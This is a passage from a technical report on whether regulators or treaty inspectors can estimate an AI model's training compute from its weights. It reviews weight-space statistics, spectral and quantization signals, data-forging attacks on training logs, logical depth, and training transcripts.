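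Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses to produce a model, including compute for teacher models, data preparation and discarded versions. They argue that if some activities are exempt, developers will have a reason to shift work into them. They criticize the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, for recommending that developers count only the end-to-end training run and leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations.

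Recalculating intermediate results to save memory can push a training run over a compute threshold, so the dispute over whether to count these repeated calculations can determine whether a rule applies. The European Commission, like the Forum, excludes them. The relevant sentence in California's law doesn't mention them, although the chips do perform those operations.

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out the compute behind open models and datasets that they got for free, because that compute is often impossible to trace and because anyone else could use the same models and datasets. The Commission, by contrast, includes the earlier training of any weights that a developer reuses. To prevent abuse, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count the compute behind anything the same developer had released within about the previous six months.

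Their other exception covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. It is meant to give developers no reason to skimp on that work. But this training adjusts the weights with the same arithmetic as any other fine-tuning, so an auditor would have to judge what the developer was trying to achieve and whether the training also made the model more capable.

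Including compute spent outside the final training run comes closer to measuring what it took to make the model, but the total is much harder to audit. The final run is one large job with a clear beginning and end, while the work around it may consist of thousands of smaller jobs, some of which helped several models or were done by other companies. If an experiment improved the training of four later models, its compute could count toward the first, all four, or none. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear.

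Their most useful proposal is probably the itemized report, in which a developer lists each activity, explains how it estimated the compute, and gives a reason for anything it left out. A regulator could then check the main run closely and treat the other figures as less certain, or recalculate the total if the rules changed. They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, since a developer who buys data from another company may not know how much compute went into producing it but will know how much it paid.

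An itemized report would be enough for a domestic regulator that uses the total to decide which models to examine more closely. In a treaty between rivals, a state could hide work under any exemption and use any disputed item to accuse the other side. Such a treaty might do better to limit the total computation a state's computers perform, which would avoid having to assign every job to a model.

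## Statistical traces of training in the weights

A network's weights begin as random numbers and become less random in fairly regular, measurable ways during training. If this change tracked the amount of training closely enough, an inspector could use it to estimate the number of training tokens, D, without relying on the developer's word. Small experiments have done something similar very accurately, but only on networks whose training recipe the experimenters already knew.

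### Reading the epoch from a network's weights

Researchers study these marks with model zoos, which are large populations of networks trained systematically, with each network's settings, weights and test results kept. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) explains that a zoo with intermediate checkpoints also records each network's path through training. Researchers can then train software to predict facts about a network from its weights, using the zoo's records as the right answers.

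Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, built one zoo from 1,000 networks of just 100 weights each, which learned to recognize Tetris shapes. They used the weights to predict the epoch, meaning how many times a network had gone through its training data. They measured the accuracy of the predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

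A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the average epoch scores 0. Their best predictors scored about 0.97.

*Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) studies a larger network, ResNet-18, which recognizes images and has about 12 million weights. Its method, SANE, cuts the weights into short strips and trains a transformer to compress and rebuild them. Averaging the compressed strips gives a short description of the whole network, and a weighted sum of the numbers in that description predicts how many epochs the network had been trained for.

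The table shows results for networks the predictor was not fitted to. The last column gives the typical error implied by R², assuming a 50-epoch run with evenly spaced checkpoints.

| Network | Training images | R² for the epoch | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.5 epochs |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.992 | 1.3 epochs |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.980 | 2.0 epochs |
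| Small network, 2,500 weights | MNIST | 0.958 | 3.0 epochs |
| Small network, 2,500 weights | SVHN | 0.930 | 3.8 epochs |
| Small network, 12,000 weights | CIFAR-10 | 0.771 | 6.9 epochs |

The signal is strong enough to detect without SANE. Simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as their average and spread, scored higher than SANE on both the Tiny-ImageNet networks (0.999) and the small CIFAR-10 networks (0.923). The raw weights of the small CIFAR-10 networks scored only 0.636.

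The setting makes the task easy, however, because all the networks in a zoo have the same architecture and learn from the same images. The ResNet-18 networks also followed the same kind of learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rises and then falls over the run. Anything that changes steadily during training, even the overall size of the weights, can therefore indicate how long a network has trained, because it changes at about the same pace in every network. In a model from another developer, trained with a different learning rate, the same quantity would change at an unknown pace.

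An inspector could try to build a zoo, or collection of trained networks, that matches the model under inspection. SANE learned from 140 networks in each ResNet-18 zoo. Training 140 models at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP each would take 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and the inspector would still need to know the developer's training recipe to copy it. The epoch gives only a position within a training run, so the inspector would also have to know how much data each epoch contained to convert it into a number of operations.

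### Counting the images used for fine-tuning

A related experiment recovered the amount of training data directly. Many people adapt image generators with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices for each layer. The product of the two matrices is the change to that layer's weights. A LoRA file therefore separates the effect of fine-tuning from what the model learned before.

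Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, fine-tuned more than 2,000 copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion on image sets of known size. Smaller sets produced larger changes to the weights, probably because the model overfits a handful of images faster. To estimate the set size for a new model, their program matches each layer to the most similar layer among sample models, then picks the size that occurs most often among the matches.

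The average error was 0.36 images for sets of one to six images, 1.5 for sets of up to 50, and 42 for sets of up to 1,000. In the largest range, the program only had to choose between five sizes (1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 images), and it chose correctly 92% of the time.

Counting the training images comes closer to answering the inspector's question than predicting an epoch does, but both methods rely on sample models that share a base model and fine-tuning procedure with the models in the test. The number of images also doesn't determine the number of operations, because a developer can train on the same six images once or a thousand times.

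### Eigenvalues and heavy tails

A more general approach is to look for a signature of training that doesn't depend on a matching model zoo. A single weight matrix, W, turns a layer's inputs into its outputs and stretches some combinations of inputs more than others. To measure the stretching, researchers calculate the eigenvalues of W^T W, where W^T is the transpose of W (W with its rows and columns swapped). Each eigenvalue is the square of one stretch factor. For example, if W triples one input and leaves another unchanged, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1.

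The full set of eigenvalues is the matrix's spectrum. Anyone with the file can calculate it without any data and without running the model.

Before training, the weights are random and the spectrum has a predictable shape, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Suppose a layer has n inputs and a smaller number of outputs, m, and its random weights have an average of zero and a variance of 1/n. If the layer is large, nearly all the eigenvalues lie between

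(1 − √(m/n))² and (1 + √(m/n))²

With 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs, these limits are 0.25 and 2.25. A chart of the eigenvalues looks like a smooth hump with sharp edges.

Training strengthens the directions that matter for the task, which pushes some eigenvalues far beyond the upper edge. The chart then has a long tail on the right, where the density of eigenvalues of size x falls roughly as x^−α. A lower α means a heavier tail, since doubling x divides the density by about four when α is 2 and by about sixteen when α is 4.

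Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney built a theory called heavy-tailed self-regularization around this pattern. According to their rule of thumb, well-trained layers have an α between 2 and 6. A higher value suggests too little training, and a lower one suggests that the layer has memorized its data. Other researchers have used α to decide which layers to shrink and when to stop training.

### How spectra change over a long run

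In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the one an inspector would want. They trained language models of the same size and design, with about 1 billion weights, on 20 billion, 100 billion and 400 billion tokens, and compared them with a published model trained on 4 trillion. By the 6ND formula, the training compute ranged from 1.2 × 10^20 to 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a factor of 200.

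The heavy tail was already forming after 20 billion training tokens. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the spectrum kept roughly the same shape from then on. In the attention layers, the spectra developed isolated large values from 100 billion tokens, along with several narrow peaks that the heavy-tail theory doesn't predict.

The overall size of the matrices was also an unreliable measure of training length. It grew until about 100 billion tokens and then shrank, so a value below the peak could come from a model trained on either fewer or more tokens than that.

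An inspector who knew the training recipe might still be able to use the attention layers to tell the model trained on 20 billion tokens from the one trained on 400 billion. But Borodin and colleagues were not trying to estimate token counts, and they say the field still needs better mathematical descriptions of these spectra. Their results also cover only one family of models, trained with one optimization method.

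Later training stages left even less of a trace. When Borodin and colleagues trained finished models further on mathematics, code or other specialized text, the eigenvalues hardly changed. The further training mostly changed the directions in which the matrices stretched, rather than the amount of stretching. Restoring the old stretch factors in the adapted models did not change the models' quality. For a model with 7 billion weights, the further training used only 20 billion tokens, 0.5% of the 4 trillion used before, so a small change is unsurprising. But an inspector looking at the spectrum would probably miss the extra stage.

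### A score from the last layer

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, tried to put the heavy-tail theory on a firmer statistical footing. (Mahoney is one of them.) From a simplified mathematical model of training, they derived a score called the free energy, which needs only the eigenvalues of the last layer. For m eigenvalues it is

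F = (λ / 2m) × (sum of the eigenvalues) − (1 / 2m) × (sum of their logarithms) + ½ ln(2π / λ)

A lower score F is better. The constant λ sets how heavily the score penalizes large weights. When λ is chosen to minimize F, the formula reduces to a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' average to their geometric mean. Three eigenvalues of 1 give a ratio of 1, which adds nothing to the score. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.25 have an average of 1.75 and a geometric mean of 1, which adds 0.28.

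They also showed that, under their assumptions, the score is best when the tail is moderately heavy. This fits the idea that there is a good range for α.

The score followed the course of training very closely. As two Pythia models learned, with 1 billion and 12 billion weights, its correlation with their error on a test text was 0.986 and 0.965. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.)

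Comparing finished models gives weaker evidence. The score's correlation with test accuracy was −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. Both correlations are in the expected direction, but with only six models in each group, neither is statistically significant by the usual standard. The score showed no relation to accuracy in vision transformers, or in networks that randomly switch off some units before the last layer during training.

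An inspector can't easily use the close match within a run. Wilson and colleagues got it by setting λ from the checkpoint with the lowest test error, and they had the run's other checkpoints for comparison. An inspector with only the finished file has a single checkpoint. Even a perfect score of this kind would only estimate the model's error, which the inspector can already measure by running the model. The inspector would still face the earlier difficulty of inferring compute from error.

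### Changing the metrics without changing the model

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) criticised the whole approach in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They argued that a measure of how well a model is trained should give nearly the same result for two networks that behave the same way. They then changed the weights of trained networks while preserving their behaviour, and checked whether the metrics changed.

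The simplest change is rescaling. In a network with two weight matrices and a step between them that replaces negative numbers with zero, a developer can multiply every weight in the first matrix by 10 and divide every weight in the second by 10 without changing the output for any input. But multiplying the first matrix by its transpose now gives eigenvalues 100 times as large, and doing the same with the second gives eigenvalues one hundredth as large. A developer can therefore set any metric that depends on the size of these eigenvalues to almost any value.

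Rescaling a whole matrix doesn't affect α, which depends only on the shape of the spectrum's tail. But a developer could change the spectrum's shape while keeping the outputs identical by using a different factor for each unit between the two matrices. The same method can alter the free energy of a last layer.

Mason-Williams and colleagues changed α by another method. In many trained networks, some layers are "robust", meaning that resetting a layer's weights to their starting values, or replacing them with new random ones, does little harm. They trained 100 small networks to recognize handwritten digits, which averaged 96.8% accuracy. Each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8, well within the good range.

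Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer to its starting values reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but in many of these networks the layer's α moved far outside the good range. Fresh random values reduced accuracy to roughly that of guessing, yet a noticeable share of these networks kept a good α of around 5. A layer's α is therefore an unreliable guide to the network's accuracy.

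They also generated 10,000 untrained layers and found that a small but noticeable share already had an α between 2 and 6. An inspector relying on α would have wrongly classified those layers as well trained.

The results were similar for larger networks. Layers were replaced one at a time, ten times each, in two image models (ResNet34 and a vision transformer) and two language models (GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large). The correlation between α and performance was between −0.134 and 0.006, which is close to zero. In the GPT-2 models, replacing a layer often made almost no difference to performance, regardless of how α changed. Tests on Pythia-1B gave consistent results.

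Mason-Williams and colleagues accept part of the heavy-tail claim, that ordinary trained networks tend to have an α in the good range, but attribute this at least partly to how developers choose starting values and to the training algorithm. When they forced α to stay between 2 and 6, 10 and 12, or 18 and 20 during training, all three groups of networks reached similar accuracy. They tested whether the metrics measure quality, but not whether they measure the length of training, so their results don't contradict the changes that Borodin and colleagues observed or the close match that Wilson and colleagues found within a run.

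A developer who wants to hide compute can reset a layer to random values or rescale the weights in minutes, so an inspector can't dismiss a reset layer as something no normal training run produces. Defenders of the theory could reasonably make that argument when researchers compare models from developers who have no reason to interfere with them.

### Traces of the data and its order

Some marks of training are much harder to explain away because they depend on random choices made during one particular run. For example, developers normally shuffle their training text, and a language model retains text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. The finished model therefore contains a faint trace of the shuffled order.

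Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this to test whether one model descends from another. They take a sample of texts from the original training run, measure the probability that the suspected descendant assigns to each, and check whether the probabilities rise with the texts' position in the run. Because some texts are easier to predict than others, they can subtract an unrelated model's result for each text. The training order was shuffled, so it should show no relation to the suspect's probabilities if the suspect is unconnected to the run.

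They tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about 10^-8, meaning that an unrelated model would show such a strong relation by chance at most about once in 100 million tests. The test could also distinguish two Pythia models of the same size and design that had been trained on largely the same text in different orders.

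For an inspector, this is strong evidence that a model is connected to a particular record of training, but the inspector has to have the record first. The test doesn't count operations. A p-value also depends heavily on the number of texts in the sample. With a correlation of 0.02, for example, 10,000 texts give a p-value of about 0.02 and 100,000 give about 10^-10, although the model and its training are the same. (An inspector can use the same kind of memory to check a developer's records.)

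The amount of training may also leave a trace of this sort. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another. They then examined its activations, the numbers a network calculates while processing a text. The average activations for the six sets lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. A simple predictor could tell facts from the first and last sets apart with about 90% accuracy. After 30 more epochs of training on all the sets mixed together, accuracy was still 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

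When the model went through one set 15 times instead of 5, that set moved further toward the "recent" end of the line. A set's position therefore reflects both how much and how recently the model trained on it, and an inspector could not separate the two without knowing one of them.

Other methods estimate what data a model was trained on. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares a base model with its fine-tuned version to estimate the share of each type of text in the fine-tuning data. In tests on small models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples in known proportions, the average error per share was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a way to select texts from a large collection as a substitute for a model's unknown fine-tuning data. In some cases, a model trained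 on the substitute performed almost as well as the original.

Neither method shows how much data a model was trained on, because a mix of 60% code and 40% prose has the same proportions at a billion tokens as at a trillion.

### Estimating tokens from rounding damage

Nobody appears to have published a method that estimates the training tokens or FLOP of an unknown large language model from its weights alone, with a measured error. The closest candidate comes from research on compressing models. Quantization, which saves memory by rounding each weight to a format with fewer bits, usually raises the model's loss a little. An inspector can measure the increase by rounding a copy of the weights and running both versions on the same text.

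*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports that rounding does more damage to models that have trained for longer. The study covers more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints from six sizes of Pythia, with up to 206 billion training tokens. For N weights, D tokens and P bits per weight, the best fit was

increase in loss = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

In the earlier example, a developer trains a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens but declares 1 trillion. At 4 bits per weight, the formula predicts an increase in loss of 0.10 for the declared run and 0.40 for the real one. That difference of 0.30 is almost six times the 0.053 that the ordinary scaling law gave for the same two runs. The token estimate is also much less sensitive to measurement error. If the inspector's measurement of the increase were 10% too high, the estimate would be only about 20%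 too high.

If the formula held for every model, it would largely solve the inspector's problem. The study proposes using rounding damage to judge whether a model is fully trained, but it does not test how well the formula recovers an unknown token count. Also, 15 trillion tokens is more than 70 times the largest token count used to fit the formula.

The bigger problem is that the damage from rounding may have little to do with the number of tokens. Developers usually reduce the learning rate during a run, so later checkpoints have both more tokens and smaller training steps. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) separated the two by examining SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of an 11-trillion-token run. After an initial rise, the damage stayed fairly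 level for trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall.

Researchers trained a model with 160 million weights and ended the run at several points between roughly 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, reducing the learning rate each time. All the versions suffered similar damage from rounding their weights. An inspector who estimated training compute from that damage would have reached about the same figure for models whose actual compute differed by up to a factor of ten.

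The result fits the original study's explanation of the damage. Late in training, the weights barely change between checkpoints, so rounding pushes them outside the narrow range in which they have been moving. Smaller training steps would narrow that range regardless of how many tokens came before.

Token count may still have some influence. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that when the learning rate fell gradually over the whole run, longer runs changed the damage, but the highest learning rate in the schedule mattered more. An inspector who knew the full schedule might therefore learn something from the test. But the schedule is part of the training record, and a developer who is lying about the number of tokens could lie about the schedule too.

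A developer could also lower the rounding damage by averaging several versions of a model, which some developers already do to improve quality. Averaging reduced the damage below that of any single version. In SmolLM3, training on longer passages reduced the damage even though it added compute, and a later stage that taught reasoning increased it.

Researchers who need training compute figures for large numbers of models still get them from documents. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions from training, takes its data from model cards, code repositories and papers. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) estimates the number of training tokens for the Qwen2.5 models from the developer's published total and the pattern of the previous generation, even though anyone could download the models' weights. It estimates 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model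 and 10.5 trillion for each of the others.

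## Why one set of weights fits many training histories

The traces described so far each fail for a different reason, and better statistics might fix some of them. But developers can reach exactly the same weights by routes that take very different amounts of compute, and no test of the weights alone can distinguish these routes.

### One file, several totals

Call everything a developer did to produce a model its history, h. The history ends with weights W(h) and takes an amount of compute C(h). Whatever method the inspector uses, it gives the same answer for identical files. It can therefore be right about every model only if, for every pair of histories,

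W(h₁) = W(h₂) implies C(h₁) = C(h₂)

A single pair of training histories with the same final weights but different compute totals violates this condition. If the legal limit falls between the two totals, the method can't even show whether the developer exceeded it.

Such pairs are easy to construct. Suppose a straightforward run takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the software does the arithmetic in a fixed order, so that repeating a step gives exactly the same result. The table lists other ways to produce the same file.

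| History | Compute |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model once, without interruption | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The software also recalculates intermediate results to save memory | 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on a branch, abandons it and goes back to the earlier checkpoint | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The model spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on practice tasks that it always fails, so the weights don't change | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
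| Someone copies the finished file | None |

Two of these totals are above California's threshold of 10^26. A regulator can remove some of the ambiguity by specifying what counts, as the European Commission does by leaving out recalculated results. The failed practice tasks are harder to exclude, because the EU's cumulative total includes such attempts and California's probably does too.

Copied weights raise a different problem, because their new owner did not train them. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, that people can copy weights undetectably. A state caught with a forbidden model could say it got the file from someone else.

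These histories are not equally likely. Few companies would pay for a huge amount of arithmetic that achieves nothing, so an analyst estimating the compute of ordinary models can reasonably ignore that possibility. An inspector looking for cheats can't, because the developer knows which histories look normal and only needs one with less compute that would also explain the weights.

### At least and at most

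Proving that training used at most X FLOP takes different evidence from proving that it used at least X FLOP. A developer who has to stay below a compute limit needs to prove the "at most" claim.

Most proposed treaty limits are ceilings of this kind. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. One of the four would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25 and the other two above 10^27. Three of the four would also require a licence or monitoring above a lower threshold of 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP.

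Examining the weights cannot prove that a developer stayed below a compute ceiling. Any history that produces a given file could also have included an abandoned branch of training of any length, which would have raised the total compute without changing the file. The totals consistent with the file therefore have no upper limit.

Evidence that training used at least a certain amount of compute could still expose a developer that exceeded a limit. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and an inspector can prove that training took at least 2 × 10^26, the developer has broken the rule. If the inspector can prove only that it took at least 3 × 10^25, the developer may have complied or may be far over the limit. Even strong evidence of this kind can't prove that an honest developer complied.

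Evidence about training data has the same weakness. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues can connect a model to a particular record of training. But Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that statistical signs of training on the declared data don't rule out further training on undeclared data. Similarly, Shavit points out that publishing records of its large runs would not prove that a company hadn't trained other models in secret.

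Researchers who work on treaties therefore look outside the model for evidence that training used at most a given amount of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two main ways to show that a group of chips is not doing a large training run. The operator can show that the chips are incapable of it, or account for so many of their working hours that too few remain for such a run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests establishing how much of an actor's computing goes into AI development, then checking that part in detail. In both cases, the upper limit comes from how much arithmetic the machines can do in a given period.

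### Looking for a minimum

The weights don't establish a firm minimum for the training compute either, unless the inspector makes some assumptions. A copy command, or a simple program that contains all the values, can write out the file without doing any floating-point arithmetic.

A working model is still overwhelming evidence that somebody trained something, because nobody finds billions of useful numbers by luck. Shavit notes that the part of a model's weights held by a single chip would have far more than 2^1,000,000 possibilities even if every value were rounded to one bit. But the training could have been done on this model or any earlier model it was derived from, and the developer under inspection may have done none of it.

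To put a number on how much training the weights required, the inspector would have to know the least compute that could produce a model this good. The most efficient published method gives only an upper limit on that minimum, and algorithmic progress keeps lowering the limit. Even a single training step doesn't require a fixed amount of arithmetic. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply large matrices with an eighth fewer multiplications than the standard method, and applying it repeatedly saves more.

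An inspector who trusts the training recipe can estimate the minimum compute used. Suppose the recipe moves the weights a total distance of at most 0.01 per step, and the finished weights are a distance of 100 from their starting point. The run then took at least 10,000 steps, which the inspector can convert into a minimum number of FLOP using the batch size and the number of weights. The true figure could be much higher, because the weights rarely move in a straight line during training.

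This minimum depends on the starting point and the largest allowed step, and the developer supplies both. Shavit gives an extreme example in which the developer claims that the weights are the random values the run started from, so the distance and the minimum are both zero. Nobody would believe this about a model that can write essays, but a developer could instead claim to have started from an earlier model that was nearly as good.

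Some files contain firm evidence of the computation used to produce them. Bitcoin miners, for example, look for a number that makes the output of a scrambling function begin with many zeros. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected number of attempts, nobody knows a shortcut, and anyone can check the answer instantly. Ordinary training includes no such puzzle, and a developer who wants to understate its compute has no reason to add one.

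### Different data, nearly the same weights

The best-studied version of the many-histories problem concerns data and comes from privacy law. Europeans can ask a company to erase their personal data, and a company that has trained a model on that data may also have to remove its influence from the model, which researchers call machine unlearning. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked whether a company could prove it had done this.

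In this setting, the company gives an auditor a log with the checkpoint and data batch for every step. The auditor repeats each step and accepts the log if every result is within a small distance, ε, of the next checkpoint. Some tolerance is necessary because chips can round the same calculation differently each time. A forged log keeps the real checkpoints but pairs them with data that the company didn't use.

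Forging is possible because a training step uses the average slope over a batch, and averages over large batches vary little. If examples are drawn at random, the chance that a batch's average step is more than ε from the true mean is at most

σ² / (b × ε²)

where b is the number of examples in the batch and σ² measures how much the steps for individual examples vary. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Two large batches from the same source will therefore usually produce nearly the same step, even if they have no examples in common. Thudi and colleagues proved that, for any tolerance above zero and logs of limited length, the probability that one dataset can stand in for another approaches 1 as the batches grow.

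They also tested this on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits. When they replaced batches to remove one image from the log, the recalculated weights were about 10^-6 from the real checkpoint for batches of 1,000. The distance stayed below 10^-4 even when all the replacement images came from a pool of 1,000, a sixtieth of the dataset. They concluded that neither the weights nor a log of this kind can prove that a company didn't use a piece of data. The company can only show that it followed a process designed for outsiders to audit.

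The forged logs in these experiments have as many steps and images as the real ones, so the compute is the same. But the formula applies to each batch separately, and the real and forged batches don't have to be the same size. A step based on 10,000 examples can produce almost the same weights as a step based on 1,000, though it takes ten times as much arithmetic. Training histories that use different amounts of compute can therefore also pass through nearly the same weights.

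Later work found that forging is harder than this suggests. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other data could have produced exactly the same checkpoint. Every checkpoint sampled in its experiments met these conditions, although the earlier method would have classed those checkpoints as forgeable. Small errors also grew during further training until the final models were clearly different.

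However, requiring an exact match is often impractical. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) consider it realistic only when the auditor has the original hardware and software. They also argue that the 2023 proof covers only the forging methods known at the time. Using four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, they measured how much honest repetitions of the same step differ and compared this with the errors from forging. The table gives their results for replacing a whole batch. Float16 and bfloat16 are 16-bit number formats.

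| Number format | Largest difference between honest repetitions | Error from forging, compared with that difference |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 10^-6 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| Float16 | 7 × 10^-5 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| Bfloat16 | 6 × 10^-4 | About 100 times as large |

An auditor who sets the tolerance just above the differences seen in honest runs would easily catch these forgeries. Replacing a single example in a batch gave less consistent results. In bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than the differences in honest runs, while in some 32-bit tests it was nearly 100,000 times as large.

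Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. For LeNet, repeating a step on the same type of chip gave differences of about 10^-8, while using a different type could raise them to 10^-6. An auditor who had tested only one type of chip might set the tolerance at 10^-8 and reject an accurate log from a trainer who used another type.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable replacement data are. Under some mathematical conditions, the volume of data points that would pass at tolerance ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r depends on the model. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the volume by a factor of ten billion. A random draw would almost never produce such a point, and a statistical test would probably flag a constructed one as unusual.

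Even if forgeries are very rare, one may still exist, and a forger would search for it instead of drawing at random. Dixit and colleagues also prove that when the error surface is a simple bowl, replacing a data point with a very different one can leave the final weights almost unchanged. Large networks have far more complicated error surfaces, which may be why small errors grew in the 2023 experiments.

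On balance, the replies make a good case that known methods can't forge a whole log for a small network without detection. None of these studies tried to forge a log for a large language model, and developers usually train those in 16-bit formats, where differences between honest runs are largest. Shavit adds that a developer hiding a violation might be willing to use more compute on the false record than on the original run. All the replies also rely on an auditor who has a log and can repeat its steps, which an inspector with only the final weights can't do.

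### Logical depth

Theoretical computer science has a formal notion of the computation that went into an object, called logical depth. Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe* describes it as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history. If anyone could measure the logical depth of a weights file, the result might indicate how much compute went into training, much as separative work indicates how much effort went into enriching uranium.

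Bennett writes the object as a string of bits and considers all the programs that would produce it on a standard computer. A short program makes few arbitrary assumptions, so he treats it as a plausible explanation of the string, and its running time as the work that went into producing it. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, since the shortest program for them is essentially the list itself with an instruction to print it, which also runs quickly. The second million digits of π might be deep, because a short program can produce them but has to calculate the first million along the way.

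Bennett's article *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. If we treat such a program as an explanation of the object, the extra bits are unexplained assumptions. When s = 20, believing that explanation is like believing that a fair coin came up tails 20 times in a row, which has about a one in a million chance.

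Depth also obeys a "slow growth law", under which no deterministic process can quickly turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a random process is unlikely to (abstract of Bennett's 1988 paper, as given in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). A deep object would therefore be good evidence of a long computation in its past.

No program can calculate depth in general. That would require determining which short programs eventually finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Bennett notes that one can prove a deep object deep, with exponential effort, but can't prove a shallow object shallow. An inspector using depth would therefore face the same limit as before and could sometimes prove a lower bound but never an upper bound.

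A string's depth can also depend heavily on s. *On the logical depth function* (2013) describes strings whose depth is incomputable if only the shortest program counts, but is little more than the time needed to print them if longer programs are allowed. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi prove in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) that there is a sequence of strings whose depth grows faster than any computable function at one value of s but is computable when s is one bit larger.

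Even an exact measurement of a file's logical depth wouldn't measure its training compute, because depth depends on an object's shortest descriptions rather than its actual past. Bennett gives the example of a rock whose isotopes show that it is ancient. The rock is still shallow if a computer can simulate its aging quickly. Similarly, an abandoned branch of a training run adds nothing to a file's depth, and copying an object hardly changes its depth.

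A language model may even be shallow by this definition. The example model's 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A program that produced those weights by repeating the training would have to include the 15 trillion tokens of training text. At its loss of 2.02, the model could at best compress that text to about 2.9 bits per token, or roughly 5.5 terabytes, which is more than 300 times the size of the weights. A program that contains the weights and prints them is therefore far shorter. Unless the text has some much shorter description, printing is the better explanation by Bennett's standard, and it takes almost no computation.

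Bennett also defines the depth of one object relative to another. Given the training text, the shortest way to describe the weights may well be to repeat the training, which would be slow. But the inspector would need the text, which is part of the missing record. Relative depth would still leave out discarded work and still be uncomputable.

### Room for a counter

The file is big enough to hold a compute total. A count of 10^25 takes 84 bits, since 2^84 is about 1.9 × 10^25. That would fit in six 16-bit weights, and the example model has 8 billion. A developer could store the total in the file's header, or in the last binary digit of 84 different weights, with practically no effect on how the model performs. Training software could even update the total after every batch.

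Anyone who holds the file can write any number there, so the developer could easily replace 3 × 10^26 with 9 × 10^25. A digital signature would prove that the developer wrote the number and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the number is true. The signature would be useful in court if other evidence later showed that the number was false.

A trustworthy count of training compute requires a monitoring system that the developer doesn't control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security processors that attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording the computation behind it. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting weights would give the total. Liu and Sharma instead use software that builds a signed record during training. Either system can count only the computation it monitors, so a developer could still run part of the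 training on unmonitored machines.

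## Checking a record of the training run

Many training histories can end in the same weights, so an inspector needs the developer to declare which one took place. The developer can do this with a training transcript, a detailed record of the run. An inspector with suitable chips can test the transcript by repeating parts of the training.

### What a transcript contains

Shavit proposes that developers record a run's settings, its training data in the order the network processed them, and the checkpoints saved during training. The settings include the network's design, the learning rate and the random seed, a number from which software generates the run's "random" choices. Many training methods also keep running averages for every weight, and the next training step depends on them, so a checkpoint must include these averages as well as the weights.

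With a transcript, the inspector can use the 6ND formula to estimate the compute of the declared run, because the listed batches supply the token count missing from the weights file.

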